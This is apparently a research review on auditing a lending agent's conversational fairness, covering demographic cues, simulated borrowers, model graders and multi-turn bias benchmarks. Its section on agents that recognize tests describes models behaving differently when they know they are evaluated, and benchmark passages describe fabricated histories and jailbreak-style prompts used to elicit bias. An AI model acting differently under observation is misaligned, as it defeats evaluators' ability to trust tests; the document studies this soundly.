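In the invented deferral test, the agent granted 82% of requests that mentioned a choir and 78% of those that mentioned a mosque. Statistically, swapping one remark for the other appears to have changed the agent's decisions. To conclude that the agent disadvantages Muslim customers, the tester also has to assume that the remark is a fair stand-in for religion, that the simulated borrowers behave like real customers, that any grader rates both versions with equal accuracy, and that the agent behaves as it would when nobody is testing it. Researchers have found serious problems with the first two assumptions and some with the third. The evidence on the fourth is mostly indirect.

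### Different cues, different answers

Most tests use one type of cue per group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the choice of cue matters in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). To questions about health, salaries and legal rights from Kearney and colleagues' collection, they added cues suggesting that the user was Black or White, and male or female. The cue was a first name in a memory note, a note stating the user's race or sex, a past conversation with a real person from the group, or dialect. For dialect, GPT-5 nano rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English. The researchers gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

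For each question, researchers measured how far the cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. If two cues convey the same thing, they should move the same answers in the same direction.

| Comparison | Average correlation between shifts |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, past conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, name and stated identity | 0.84 |
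| Same race, past conversation and other cue types | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cue types | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

So how a prompt signaled race mattered more than which race it signaled. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because each shift subtracts the same no-cue answer, and any randomness in that answer affects both of the shifts being compared. But that can't easily explain why a Black name and a White name had such similar effects while a Black name and Black dialect didn't.

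The measured gap between Black and White users could even change sign depending on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Tonneau and colleagues found at least one pair of cues that favored opposite groups, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true for gender. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed 32.4% of the time with the result from the majority of cues about which race did better. Some of these reversals may involve very small gaps, since names and past conversations mostly produced ratios close to equal treatment.

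One reason for the reversals is that models rarely recognize some cues as racial. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of prompts that stated the user was Black, 9.7% of those in dialect, and under 2% of those with a past conversation. Another reason is that cues carry information besides race. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. If an agent granted deferrals 1 percentage point less often to people it took to be Black, and 3 points more often to anyone who wrote in short, simple sentences, a test that stated the user's race would show a 1-point disadvantage. A test that used a dialect with simpler sentences could show a 2-point advantage.

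The dialect comparison is also uneven. A Black name is compared with a White name, but the question rewritten in dialect was compared with the original question, which had no cue at all.

In a companion study, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues on seven models, collecting over 10 million responses to requests for advice, judgments and political writing. The correlations between cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. These are less reassuring than they look because they compare the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes in answers. If every version of a question about chest pain gets a "yes", the answers agree perfectly, but that agreement doesn't measure the effect of race.

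When Weeber and colleagues compared groups, the results varied much more by cue. Across 24 combinations of task and characteristic (age, gender or race), a name in the system prompt produced significant differences in one, a past conversation with a real person in nine, and an identity stated in the user's message in 20. On one task, the models read Reddit posts and judged whether the writer had behaved badly. Past conversations tended to make the models more accurate for Black users than for White users, and stating the user's race reversed this. But the study used only five conversations per group, so their subject matter could explain some of the reversal.

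In the deferral case, a tester who varied only the name on the account might therefore find no effect, while one who had the borrower write "as a Muslim" might find an effect that few real customers would trigger. The mosque remark falls between these two signals, and neither study tested religion or a remark made mid-conversation.

The best remedy is to use several cues that real customers would plausibly give, such as the mosque, a mention of Ramadan and a name, and to report each result separately. Averaging the results could cancel out a 4-point disadvantage on one cue and a 4-point advantage on another. Testing four cues with 400 pairs each would require 1,600 pairs, and correcting for multiple comparisons would make each result harder to establish.

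### Topic, length and clarity

Dialect and past conversations change more about a prompt than a name does. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, past conversations made prompts longer and harder to read, while the dialect version was easier to read than the original. The type of cue explained 45% of the variance in reading level, measured in US school grades. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5.2, each additional grade was associated with a salary recommendation $254 lower.

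The topic of a conversation may matter even more. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) placed real conversations before questions about salaries, health, benefits, law and politics. It tested three open models, using the PRISM conversations that Kearney and colleagues had used and 26,521 from a second collection. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. On the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about two questions out of 50. Salaries recommended after two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

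Users' conversation topics predicted these differences better than who the users were. Llama 3.1 8B recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. The researchers also compared pairs of PRISM users. The table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma 3 12B recommended for the two users in a pair.

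| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Same topic** | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| **Different topics** | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added roughly $170 to $195, and changing the group added $4 to $25. Most of the variation remained even when topic and group were both the same, partly because PRISM has only 22 broad topic categories. Because conversations vary so much, a test that uses only a handful for each group can easily show an apparent group difference that comes from this variation.

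The topic of a conversation is still partly a proxy for the user's demographic group. For example, younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary figures. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of demographic characteristics fell by a median of 15%. Telling the language models not to base their advice on any user characteristic helped only with the political questions.

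The study also suggests that scripted tests can overstate how much an agent learns about its users. Probes often detected the stereotyped group in the earlier scripted conversations about foods and hobbies, but did only modestly better than chance on real conversations. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, outperformed always guessing the largest group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency.

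In the deferral test, the mosque and the choir also differ in topic, since one is religious and the other musical. A third version in which the borrower attends evening services at a church would help. If churchgoers do as well as choir singers and mosque-goers do worse, the agent isn't just reacting to religion as a subject. For dialect, the tester can add a Standard English version with the same length and reading level as the dialect version. Past conversations are harder to match, but Tonneau and colleagues partly matched them in one dataset by grouping those that began with the same prompt.

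Each extra version adds 400 conversations at the sample size used here. Matching also removes differences found among real customers, so the result is a better estimate of how the agent reacts to the group but a worse estimate of how the group fares overall. Adjusting statistically for length and reading level requires fewer conversations, but it corrects only for differences the tester thought to measure.

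### Simulated borrowers are too easy to deal with

The model that plays the customer affects the results. Seshadri and colleagues kept the same GPT-4o retail agent and changed only the customer model. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Simulated customers were also more polite than real ones, using phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five runs with simulated customers, it succeeded with real Americans only 39.0% of the time. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with real people 30.8% of the time. Chance explains some of these differences, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the results of those same five simulated runs.

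The average absolute difference between simulated and real success rates across difficulty levels was 11.7 percentage points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator wasn't set up to imitate either group, since everyone was compared with the same set of simulated conversations. The default simulated customer therefore represented the White speakers better, but the study doesn't show how well a simulator would do if it were instructed to imitate the Black speakers.

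In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had simulators carry out the tasks from about 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the GPT-4o mini simulator wrote 418 and the GPT-5.2 simulator wrote 659. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback and disclosed more about their relationships, past and plans. Giving the simulator a persona that fitted the task made its disclosures even less realistic. This is a problem for a test of timing because a talkative simulated borrower may reveal the cue too early.

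UserLM, a model trained on real user messages, came closer to real behavior on most measures. It had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from a collection used in its training.

Simulators also tend to keep cooperating when a person would leave. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the source of this in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and averaged the difference in activations. Adding this average difference to the model's activations as it wrote made its messages shorter and more casual. Given real conversations that users had abandoned, the unmodified model predicted that the user would leave in 48% of them, compared with 67% for the most strongly steered version and 26% for GPT 5.4.

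However, when the model played a struggling math student, strong steering put mistakes in 24.7% of its messages, compared with 9.7% for real students, and it made individual user profiles less distinct. Without steering, the user-like signal faded as conversations got longer, and it faded faster when the instructions described the user's demographics. If the agent treats a cue at turn 8 differently from one at turn 1, this could be partly because the simulated borrower has started to sound like an assistant.

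An overly cooperative simulated borrower can hide a real gap. In the earlier pay-stub example, mosque-goers lost the deferral more often only because the agent asked more of them for documents and some gave up. If simulated borrowers never give up, nobody loses the deferral, and the tester finds no gap in decisions. Too much cooperation doesn't necessarily create a false gap, because the same simulator plays both versions of the borrower.

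Basing simulators on real users helps. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people got help with math or writing. They then gave a simulator profiles of those people's habits, such as message length and how they gave feedback. With these profiles, the correlation between ratings of assistants from simulated and human conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for math and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. This is good evidence that such simulators can rank assistants, but it doesn't show that they can detect one assistant treating two groups differently.

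The safest check is therefore to run part of the test with real people. The tester could randomly assign each participant the mosque or choir remark and let them write everything else. Dou and colleagues paid $5.33 to $6.50 per human conversation and about $0.10 per simulated one. At those prices, 400 pairs would cost roughly $4,300 to $5,200 with people and $80 with simulators. The 12,000 pairs needed to detect a half-point gap would cost at least $128,000 with people. A tester with less money could use a smaller human sample to measure how often borrowers give up, then adjust the simulator to match.

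### Stereotypes from the simulator

A paired test can also mislead when the tester tells the simulator which group to play, because the simulator may change more than the group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models write self-descriptions as members of different demographic groups. The descriptions varied more for some groups than for others, and some groups' descriptions contained more words that marked them as different. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) summarizes research in which models replaced the position they were supposed to argue with one that fit a stereotype of their persona.

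A paired test can mislead if the simulator adds stereotyped details to a borrower. Suppose the instructions for one simulated borrower say "You are Muslim". The simulator might have the borrower object to paying interest or mention sending money to relatives abroad. The agent could then ask about the borrower's other payments, as it would have asked a non-Muslim borrower who sent money abroad. The test would record an extra question for the Muslim borrower, but the simulator would have supplied the reason for it. A favorable stereotype could instead hide a gap in treatment, for instance by making the borrower unusually polite.

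Some tests use stereotypes deliberately. *StabilityBench* (2026) gives simulated users writing styles that might trigger assumptions about gender or class, and states that these styles don't represent real traits of the groups. This design can show how an agent responds to a stereotype, but not how it treats the people being stereotyped.

The tester can avoid most of this by leaving religion out of the simulator's instructions and inserting the remark at turn 4 from a script. But the remark would still be in the conversation the simulator reads, and the simulator might start adapting the borrower's behavior to it at turn 5. To prevent that, the tester can replace the remark with a neutral one, such as "I'm busy in the evenings until then", in the simulator's view of both copies, while the agent still receives the message that mentions the mosque or the choir. This makes the test somewhat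 less realistic. The simulated borrower will lack the context to understand the agent if it mentions the mosque, and it can't react as a Muslim customer might if the agent became less friendly just after the remark.

### Errors by model graders

The agent's decisions don't need a grader if the software records them. Tone is different, and testers often have another language model rate it.

Such graders agree with people fairly well when ratings are averaged. In *SimulatorArena*, GPT-4o's ratings of the human conversations correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the participants' own ratings, after the researchers averaged both over groups of conversations. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, which may partly explain why Abeliuk and colleagues' correlation for individual answers was only 0.42. Graders may also be robust to some biases. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating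 and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested six graders on answers with 11 types of bias inserted, and the strongest models generally gave the biased versions lower scores. But length is a known problem, as *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) notes, so a grader might rate the replies to mosque-goers higher just because they are longer.

Errors have different consequences depending on whether they affect both versions equally. Let p be the true share of condescending replies, s the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. Then

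measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the grader catches 85% of condescending replies (s) and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones (f) in both versions, the measured gap is 75% of the true one (s − f), so a 4-point gap looks like a 3-point gap. Now suppose that 20% of replies are condescending in both versions and s is still 85%, but the grader wrongly flags 10% of acceptable replies to choir singers and 14% of those to mosque-goers. The measured shares are 25% and 28.2%, a gap of 3.2 points caused entirely by the grader's errors. Running more conversations would make this false result look more certain.

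*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends building the grader's error rates into the estimate. For the deferral test, people would rate a sample of replies from each version without knowing which version they came from, and the tester would then calculate

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (s − f)

separately for each version. Estimating a 10% false-flag rate to within 3 points takes about 380 acceptable replies per version, so people would have to read well over 760 replies in total. The correction also carries over poorly to new groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates graders using human preferences, warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

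### Agents that recognize the test

An agent that suspects a fairness test might treat both borrowers with unusual care. The gap in treatment would then shrink in the test and return with real customers. Alternatively, only one version might arouse suspicion. A remark about a mosque in the middle of a loan conversation could look more like a planted cue than a remark about a choir, and the agent might favor the mosque-goer to be safe.

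No published study appears to have tested whether models recognize demographic fairness tests and change their decisions as a result. The closest observation comes from *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), in which AI characters answered a long series of questions in one conversation. A character designed to be skeptical guessed that the evaluators were checking whether its advice changed between scenarios. Suspicion grew during the session, but the researchers asked each character each question only once.

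There is better evidence that recognizing a test can reduce a different kind of bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined cases in which a note about a donation influenced models' answers. Adding a sentence telling the model it was being evaluated greatly reduced this influence. That also suggests the models weren't already suppressing the bias in the ordinary test.

Other findings suggest the problem is smaller. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models behaved measurably differently when they thought they were being observed, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little connection to their behavior. Evaluators still take the possibility seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested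 so often.

A sensible precaution for the lender is to build the test from real customer conversations, insert the cue among other incidental details, and start every run in a fresh session. The tester can also repeat the test with a sentence telling the agent that this is an evaluation. If the gap disappears when that sentence is added, the agent can behave differently when it knows it is being tested, and the ordinary version is probably closer to what customers get. If the gap stays the same, knowing about the test probably has little effect, unless the agent also recognized the ordinary version as a test. Repeating the test doubles the number of runs, and using real conversations requires getting permission and removing personal details without making the text look artificial.

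## What do conversational fairness benchmarks measure?

Before building its own test, the lender might look for an existing benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the results. Several benchmarks now test fairness over multiple turns, but most measure how readily a model makes or accepts prejudiced statements about a social group. Such statements are a real problem, but the borrower faces a different one, because an agent could reject every insulting claim about Muslims and still ask mosque-goers for extra pay stubs.

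To measure disparate treatment by the deferral agent, a benchmark would have to vary the user's identity while holding the case constant, let the user and the agent respond to each other, and score what the agent does. No published benchmark appears to combine all three.

### Conversations that lead to a biased question

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FairMT-Bench*, assembled 10,195 five-turn conversations from stereotypes and abusive statements that people had posted on social media. The conversations cover age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. The user's messages come from a script, while the model under test writes its own replies, which stay in the conversation. There are six tasks:

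| Task | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Anaphora ellipsis | Names a group early on, then calls it only "they" |
| Scattered questions | Spreads the parts of a stereotype over several messages |
| Jailbreak tips | Tries to mislead the model into a biased answer |
| Interference from misinformation | Supplies biased claims, then asks a question about them |
| Negative feedback | Keeps objecting when the model declines |
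| Fixed format | Gets the model used to an answer format with harmless questions, then asks a biased one |

The main score is the bias rate, the share of conversations that end in a biased reply. GPT-4 labels the model's final reply in each conversation as biased or not, based on the conversation and the original statement.

The six models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In the conversations based on stereotypes, the average bias rate ranged from 11.4% for Gemma 7B to 22.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking depended heavily on the task. Mistral 7B had the highest rate on misinformation (58.1%) and the second-lowest on anaphora (4.7%). Researchers still use the conversations themselves. For example, *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) used them to test a way of reducing bias by temporarily damping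 parts of a model.

Fan and colleagues also sent the models each conversation's last message by itself. Five of the six models gave biased replies more often when they had the whole conversation, and for stereotypes the increase was usually 5 to 10 percentage points. The sixth, Gemma 7B, gave biased replies less often with the whole conversation than with the last message alone.

This comparison changes the information available to the model as well as the number of turns. In one example, the user mentions Muslims and later asks whether "they" are more likely to be terrorists. Without the earlier messages, the prompt doesn't identify "they", so the model has little opportunity to express a bias against Muslims in particular. The rate rose clearly with the full conversation on three tasks, and two of these, anaphora and scattered questions, are designed to put essential information in the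 earlier turns. On misinformation, negative feedback and fixed format, the rates were similar or slightly lower with the full conversation.

The bias rate also tended to rise from turn to turn and to jump at the last one. Fan and colleagues interpret this as bias accumulating. But many scripts put the most loaded question at the end, which could produce the same pattern even if earlier replies did not influence later ones.

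A later, harder set was made from conversations on which the original six models had done worst. Fifteen models had average bias rates of 25% to 83% on it. These rates are useful for comparing models on difficult material, but they greatly overstate how often the models would give biased replies to a typical sample of the original conversations.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025), in *CoBia*, wrote both sides of an earlier conversation in which the model appears to have made a negative claim about a group. This is possible because whoever controls the software around a model can change the history the model receives. The user's last message builds on the claim, and the test is whether the model rejects it or goes along with it.

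The researchers tested 11 models with 2,841 pairings of a group and a negative description, covering 112 groups. For comparison, they also asked about each pairing directly, with no earlier conversation. According to one automated judge, GPT-4o mini gave biased answers to 17.5% of the direct questions and in 49.7% of the constructed conversations. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 19.6% and 85.5%. Bias about national origin was the most common. Among five sizes of Qwen 2.5, larger models were not consistently more or less biased.

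The higher figures combine two versions of the test, one that presents the invented exchange as a normal conversation history and one that pastes it all into a single message. An item counts as biased if either version produces a biased answer, so each model has two chances to fail. DeepSeek-V2 16B had a bias rate of 16.5% on direct questions, 17.9% and 15.6% on the two versions separately, and 28.7% on the combined measure. Its increase therefore comes almost entirely from combining the versions. Llama 3.3 exceeded 70% on each version separately, so its increase is much more convincing.

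The measured rate also depends on the judge. With a second judge, IBM's Granite Guardian, Llama 3.3's combined rate was 48.8% instead of 85.5%, though still much higher than its rate on direct questions. Granite's agreement with human raters was barely better than chance.

Nikeghbal and colleagues present their scores as the results of a stress test, not as estimates of how often bias occurs in normal use. The test is relevant to what might happen after the lender's agent has made a prejudiced remark, but it can't show whether a borrower's mention of a mosque would lead the agent to make one.

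### Simulated users who react

In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write each user message after reading the conversation so far, instead of using a script. They gave it one of 240 stereotypes to guide each conversation, with 40 for each of the six characteristics in FairMT-Bench. They didn't show the stereotype to the model under test, and they told GPT-4o mini not to state negative stereotypes explicitly or try to bypass the model's safeguards.

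The researchers tested six models with two sets of instructions for the simulated user. One asked for neutral follow-up questions, and the other for plausible questions that might bring out subtle bias. GPT-4o mini judged every reply, counting it as biased if it endorsed, justified, or normalized a stereotype.

Gemma 3 12B gave at least one biased reply within five turns in 16.3% of conversations with the neutral instructions and 23.8% with the indirect ones. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 11.7% and 25.8%. When asked about the stereotypes directly in a single message, Gemma 3 gave biased replies only 3.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 4.2%.

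Much of that difference could arise from counting five replies instead of one. If each Gemma 3 reply independently had a 3.3% chance of being biased, 15.6% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one biased reply, close to the 16.3% measured with neutral instructions. The two percentages therefore don't establish that conversation had an effect. The calculation doesn't rule one out either, because the direct questions differed from those in the conversations.

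Hida and colleagues also reran five of FairMT-Bench's tasks on their newer models:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations with a biased reply: scripted user** | 40.7% | 48.9% |
| **Conversations with a biased reply: reacting user** | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| **Conversations with a refusal: scripted user** | 34.8% | 62.8% |
| **Conversations with a refusal: reacting user** | 9.6% | 1.0% |

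The figures for the reacting user are averages over the two sets of instructions. The figures for the scripted user count a biased reply at any of the five turns, so they aren't comparable with the original FairMT-Bench scores, which count only the last reply.

Conversations with the reacting user averaged 4.6 to 5.0 across the models on a five-point coherence scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 for the scripted ones. How biased some models were relative to the others also differed between the two tests. Olmo 3 7B had a relatively high bias rate with the scripts and a lower one with the reacting user, while Gemma 3 looked relatively worse with the reacting user. Hida and colleagues caution that the two tests differ in other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of letting the user react.

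### Why longer conversations can look more biased

There are two ways to report bias over several turns. The per-turn rate is the share of replies at a particular turn that are biased. The cumulative rate is the share of conversations with at least one biased reply up to and including that turn.

The cumulative rate can never fall, because a conversation that has entered the count stays in it. It rises whenever a biased reply comes from a conversation that hasn't already had one. If every reply has the same probability p of being biased, independently of the others, then

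cumulative rate after n turns = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a constant per-turn rate of 4%, the cumulative rate is 4% after one turn, 18.5% after five and 33.5% after ten, even though the model is no more biased at turn 10 than at turn 1. The cumulative rate can stay level while the per-turn rate is above zero only if the biased replies keep coming from the same conversations.

Hida and colleagues extended their conversations from five to ten turns and found no consistent rise in the per-turn rates of biased replies. But 7.9% to 11.3% of conversations, depending on the model, had their first biased reply between turns 6 and 10. The average increase was largest for stereotypes about religion (13.3 points) and smallest for those about age (5.0 points).

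A test that stops at five turns will miss some conversations where bias appears later. But these late cases don't mean that the models were getting worse. Gemma 3 gave a biased reply within five turns in 16.3% or 23.8% of conversations, depending on the instructions. If the next five turns had carried the same risk, independently of the first five, they would have added about 14 or 18 points to the cumulative rate. The actual increase was 9.6 points. A likely reason is that some stereotypes produce biased replies more easily than others, and conversations about those tend to show bias early.

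A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies, and the mistakes are independent, 18% of unbiased ten-turn conversations will count as biased. To check GPT-4o mini's judgments, three of the researchers labeled 125 replies. The model's agreement with their majority label was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is reasonable, but it is still consistent with a few percent of false flags.

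In 4.6% of Phi-4's conversations and 10% of Llama 3.1's, replies went from biased to unbiased and back to biased. Long runs of biased replies were rare. A benchmark that scores only the last reply would miss many of these cases. But some of the switching may be random or due to the judge. The complete test was run only once, so it's unclear how much the pattern would change in a second run.

The same arithmetic applies to unnecessary document requests in the deferral test. An agent that makes them at random has more opportunities in ten turns than in five, so the tester should compare mosque-goers with choir singers after the same number of turns. But comparing only per-turn rates can miss a real difference. If the agent makes one unnecessary request every five turns with both groups, but drags out the mosque-goers' conversations to ten turns and finishes the choir singers' in five, the mosque-goers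 face twice as many requests. The tester should therefore also report the total number of requests and the length of each conversation.

### Scoring decisions instead of words

AgentFairBench, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, scores decisions about people. It contains 24 invented job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 patients, with no demographic information in their files except a name. Each file comes in six versions, with names that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model makes a yes-or-no decision and gives a rating:

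| Area | Decision | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Advance the candidate or not | Quality, 0 to 100 |
| Lending | Approve the loan or not | Interest-rate tier, 1 to 5 |
| Medical triage | Escalate the case or not | Urgency, 1 to 5 |

The researchers ask for these decisions under four set-ups. The model decides directly, reasons step by step first, imagines an advocate and a skeptic who reach a consensus, or says whether it would want one more piece of information. To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of a longer prompt, they also include a control with an instruction that is about as long as the request for reasoning but doesn't ask for it.

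Each of these set-ups consists of a single prompt and a single response, although they are meant to represent increasing levels of agency. One model plays both roles in the "panel", and no tool runs. Morla and colleagues say this clearly, and they corrected an earlier draft that described the panel as two agents.

The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested only Haiku and Llama in all three areas. To test for group differences, they randomly shuffled the six group labels within each file 10,000 times and checked how often the groups' average ratings were at least as far apart as in the real data.

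After correction for multiple comparisons, four of the 34 combinations of model, area and set-up showed a significant difference, all in hiring. In each of the four, candidates with White male names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. They also scored lowest overall in both the original 12 candidate files and the 12 added later. But each group had only five names, so the effect could come from particular names rather than race and gender.

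The largest gap in decisions occurred when Sonnet decided directly. It advanced 50.0% of candidates with White male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. A rule of thumb in US employment law flags a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and the rate for White male names was 77% of the rate for Black female names. Morla and colleagues regard this only as a reason to look more closely, because 24 invented candidates don't represent a real applicant pool.

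The more elaborate set-ups did not consistently increase the differences. No difference was significant in lending or triage, but with 12 files in each area, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

The information requests are the closest match to the extra pay stubs in the deferral case. In hiring, Haiku asked for more information in 10 of 60 decisions about Black women and 5 of 60 about White women, but the difference across the six groups was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.78).

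AgentFairBench is therefore closer to what the lender needs to know than a count of prejudiced statements. But it measures third-person bias, because the people in the files never talk to the model. The same is true of the call-center study by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, from which Morla and colleagues took two of their measures.

A more recent project, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), compares agents' choices, such as whether to follow a rule or work around it, across sociodemographic groups. These group identities appear to belong to the agents rather than their users, so this is a different question from how an agent treats its user.

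### Whose identity changes, and what gets scored

Some tests combine a live conversation with a description of one participant. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a simulated user with an assigned persona talks to an assistant for five turns and adapts to its replies. The assistant gets no indication that this is a test. A judge then reads the conversation and puts the assistant's final reply into one of four categories, so the benchmark still measures what the assistant says.

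*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model with no assigned identity adopts the answer of a second copy that has one, such as a Black physician, after the two disagree. Each copy first answers a question alone, then sees the previous round's answers and can change its own. The experiment either reveals the second copy's identity during the discussion or keeps it hidden.

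This is a rare example of a demographic cue that arrives partway through an exchange, because the second copy answers before it learns who its partner is. GLM 4.7 Flash became more receptive when its partner turned out to be Black instead of White. It was also more receptive to women than to men when the partner spoke as a person, not as someone's AI assistant. But eight models, three pairs of groups and two ways of presenting the partner made 48 combinations, and only three, all with GLM 4.7 Flash, showed a significant difference on all three sets of questions.

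The partner was another AI agent, and the outcome was a changed answer to a test question. The deferral agent could still show a similar bias if it gave one borrower's explanation less weight than another's.

Tang and colleagues also show that conventional benchmark scores can change with the format of the questions. They gave 11 models standard fairness questions in 22 formats, changing only how the answer choices appeared and whether the model explained its answer before or after giving it. On questions about religion, GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score was −0.109 in one format and −0.005 in another, where zero means no bias. A lender using such scores to choose between two models might pick a different one if the test had marked the answer choices with bullets instead of letters.

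The table compares the main tests by the features that matter for the deferral agent.

| Test | Does the user's identity vary? | Is the dialogue live? | Is the outcome speech or action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (FairMT-Bench) | No, the group under discussion varies | Partly: scripted user, live replies | Speech |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues (CoBia) | No, the group under discussion varies | No, only the last reply is live | Speech |
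| Hida and colleagues (DyMT-ESB) | No, the group under discussion varies | Yes | Speech |
| Morla and colleagues (AgentFairBench) | No, the name in the file varies | No | Decision, but nothing runs |
| Mayilvaghanan and colleagues | No, the call-center worker's identity varies | No | Grade for the worker |
| *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* | The simulated user has a persona | Yes | Speech |
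| Tang and colleagues | No, the identity of one of two agents varies | Yes, between agents | Change of answer |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Yes, but without matched pairs | Yes, with real people | Action |

The user study by Seshadri and colleagues comes nearest to combining all three features, and lacks only the matched pairs.

Their study also suggests a practical way to build the missing benchmark. They used 18 tasks from τ-Bench, an existing customer-service test with simulated users, working tools and an automatic check of the final database. They first removed cues to the customer's identity so that the instructions wouldn't influence how people behaved. A tester could do the same, then add a mention of a mosque or a choir at a chosen turn in otherwise matched conversations.

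The scoring would also need to change, because τ-Bench scores only whether the agent completes the task. An agent would receive the same score whether it gave a customer a refund immediately or only after asking three unnecessary questions.

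## Why can single-turn tests miss the problem?

A single-turn test sends a model one message and judges one reply. Many studies of how models treat their own users work this way. The lender's agent could pass such a test and still treat mosque-goers worse, for any of four reasons. The cue may be missing from the first message. Its effect may depend on what the borrower and the agent have already said. The agent may ask different questions after it sees the cue. Small differences at each step may add up to a large one by the end of the conversation.

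A tester can supply a missing cue or history by adding text to the prompt. But the tester usually needs a live conversation to measure the harm to the borrower from different questions or repeated small differences in treatment.

### OpenAI's audit of first replies

The main large single-turn audit is Eloundou and colleagues' 2024 study of ChatGPT, which gave models a user's name and examined their first replies. The researchers sorted about 11.4 million real first messages by subject and kept 1.1 million for analysis, with up to 20,000 from each of 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or creating a résumé. They also set aside a random sample of 100,000 to represent ordinary use. They used 30 first names that suggest a man or a woman, and 320 that also suggest someone Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Each model answered each message for two random names per group, which gave four comparisons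 between any two groups.

GPT-4o then compared the two replies, given the request but not which user had received which reply. It judged whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. The researchers hid the users' gender because GPT-4o had otherwise rated nearly any difference as harmful, and often still did when they swapped the gender labels.

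Two replies can also look stereotyped by chance, so Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. A model that suggests engineering projects to men and women equally often therefore scores zero.

On random requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for all six models, but it was higher for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on requests to write a story, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, except in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name.

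The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's judgments about gender correlated at 0.86 with average human ratings. For race, the correlation was 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and White users, 0.67 for Black and White users, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White users.

ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory of earlier chats or from a profile the user wrote. In GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the name came from memory. So even in a single-turn test, the way the software supplies a cue can change how much the cue affects the response.

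Eloundou and colleagues used only the first message for three reasons. It often makes sense by itself, it is simpler to analyze, and they couldn't replay the rest of a chat under a different name, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. For the deferral agent, the tester needs to measure, among other things, how the agent's replies change what the user writes next.

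### The cue comes later

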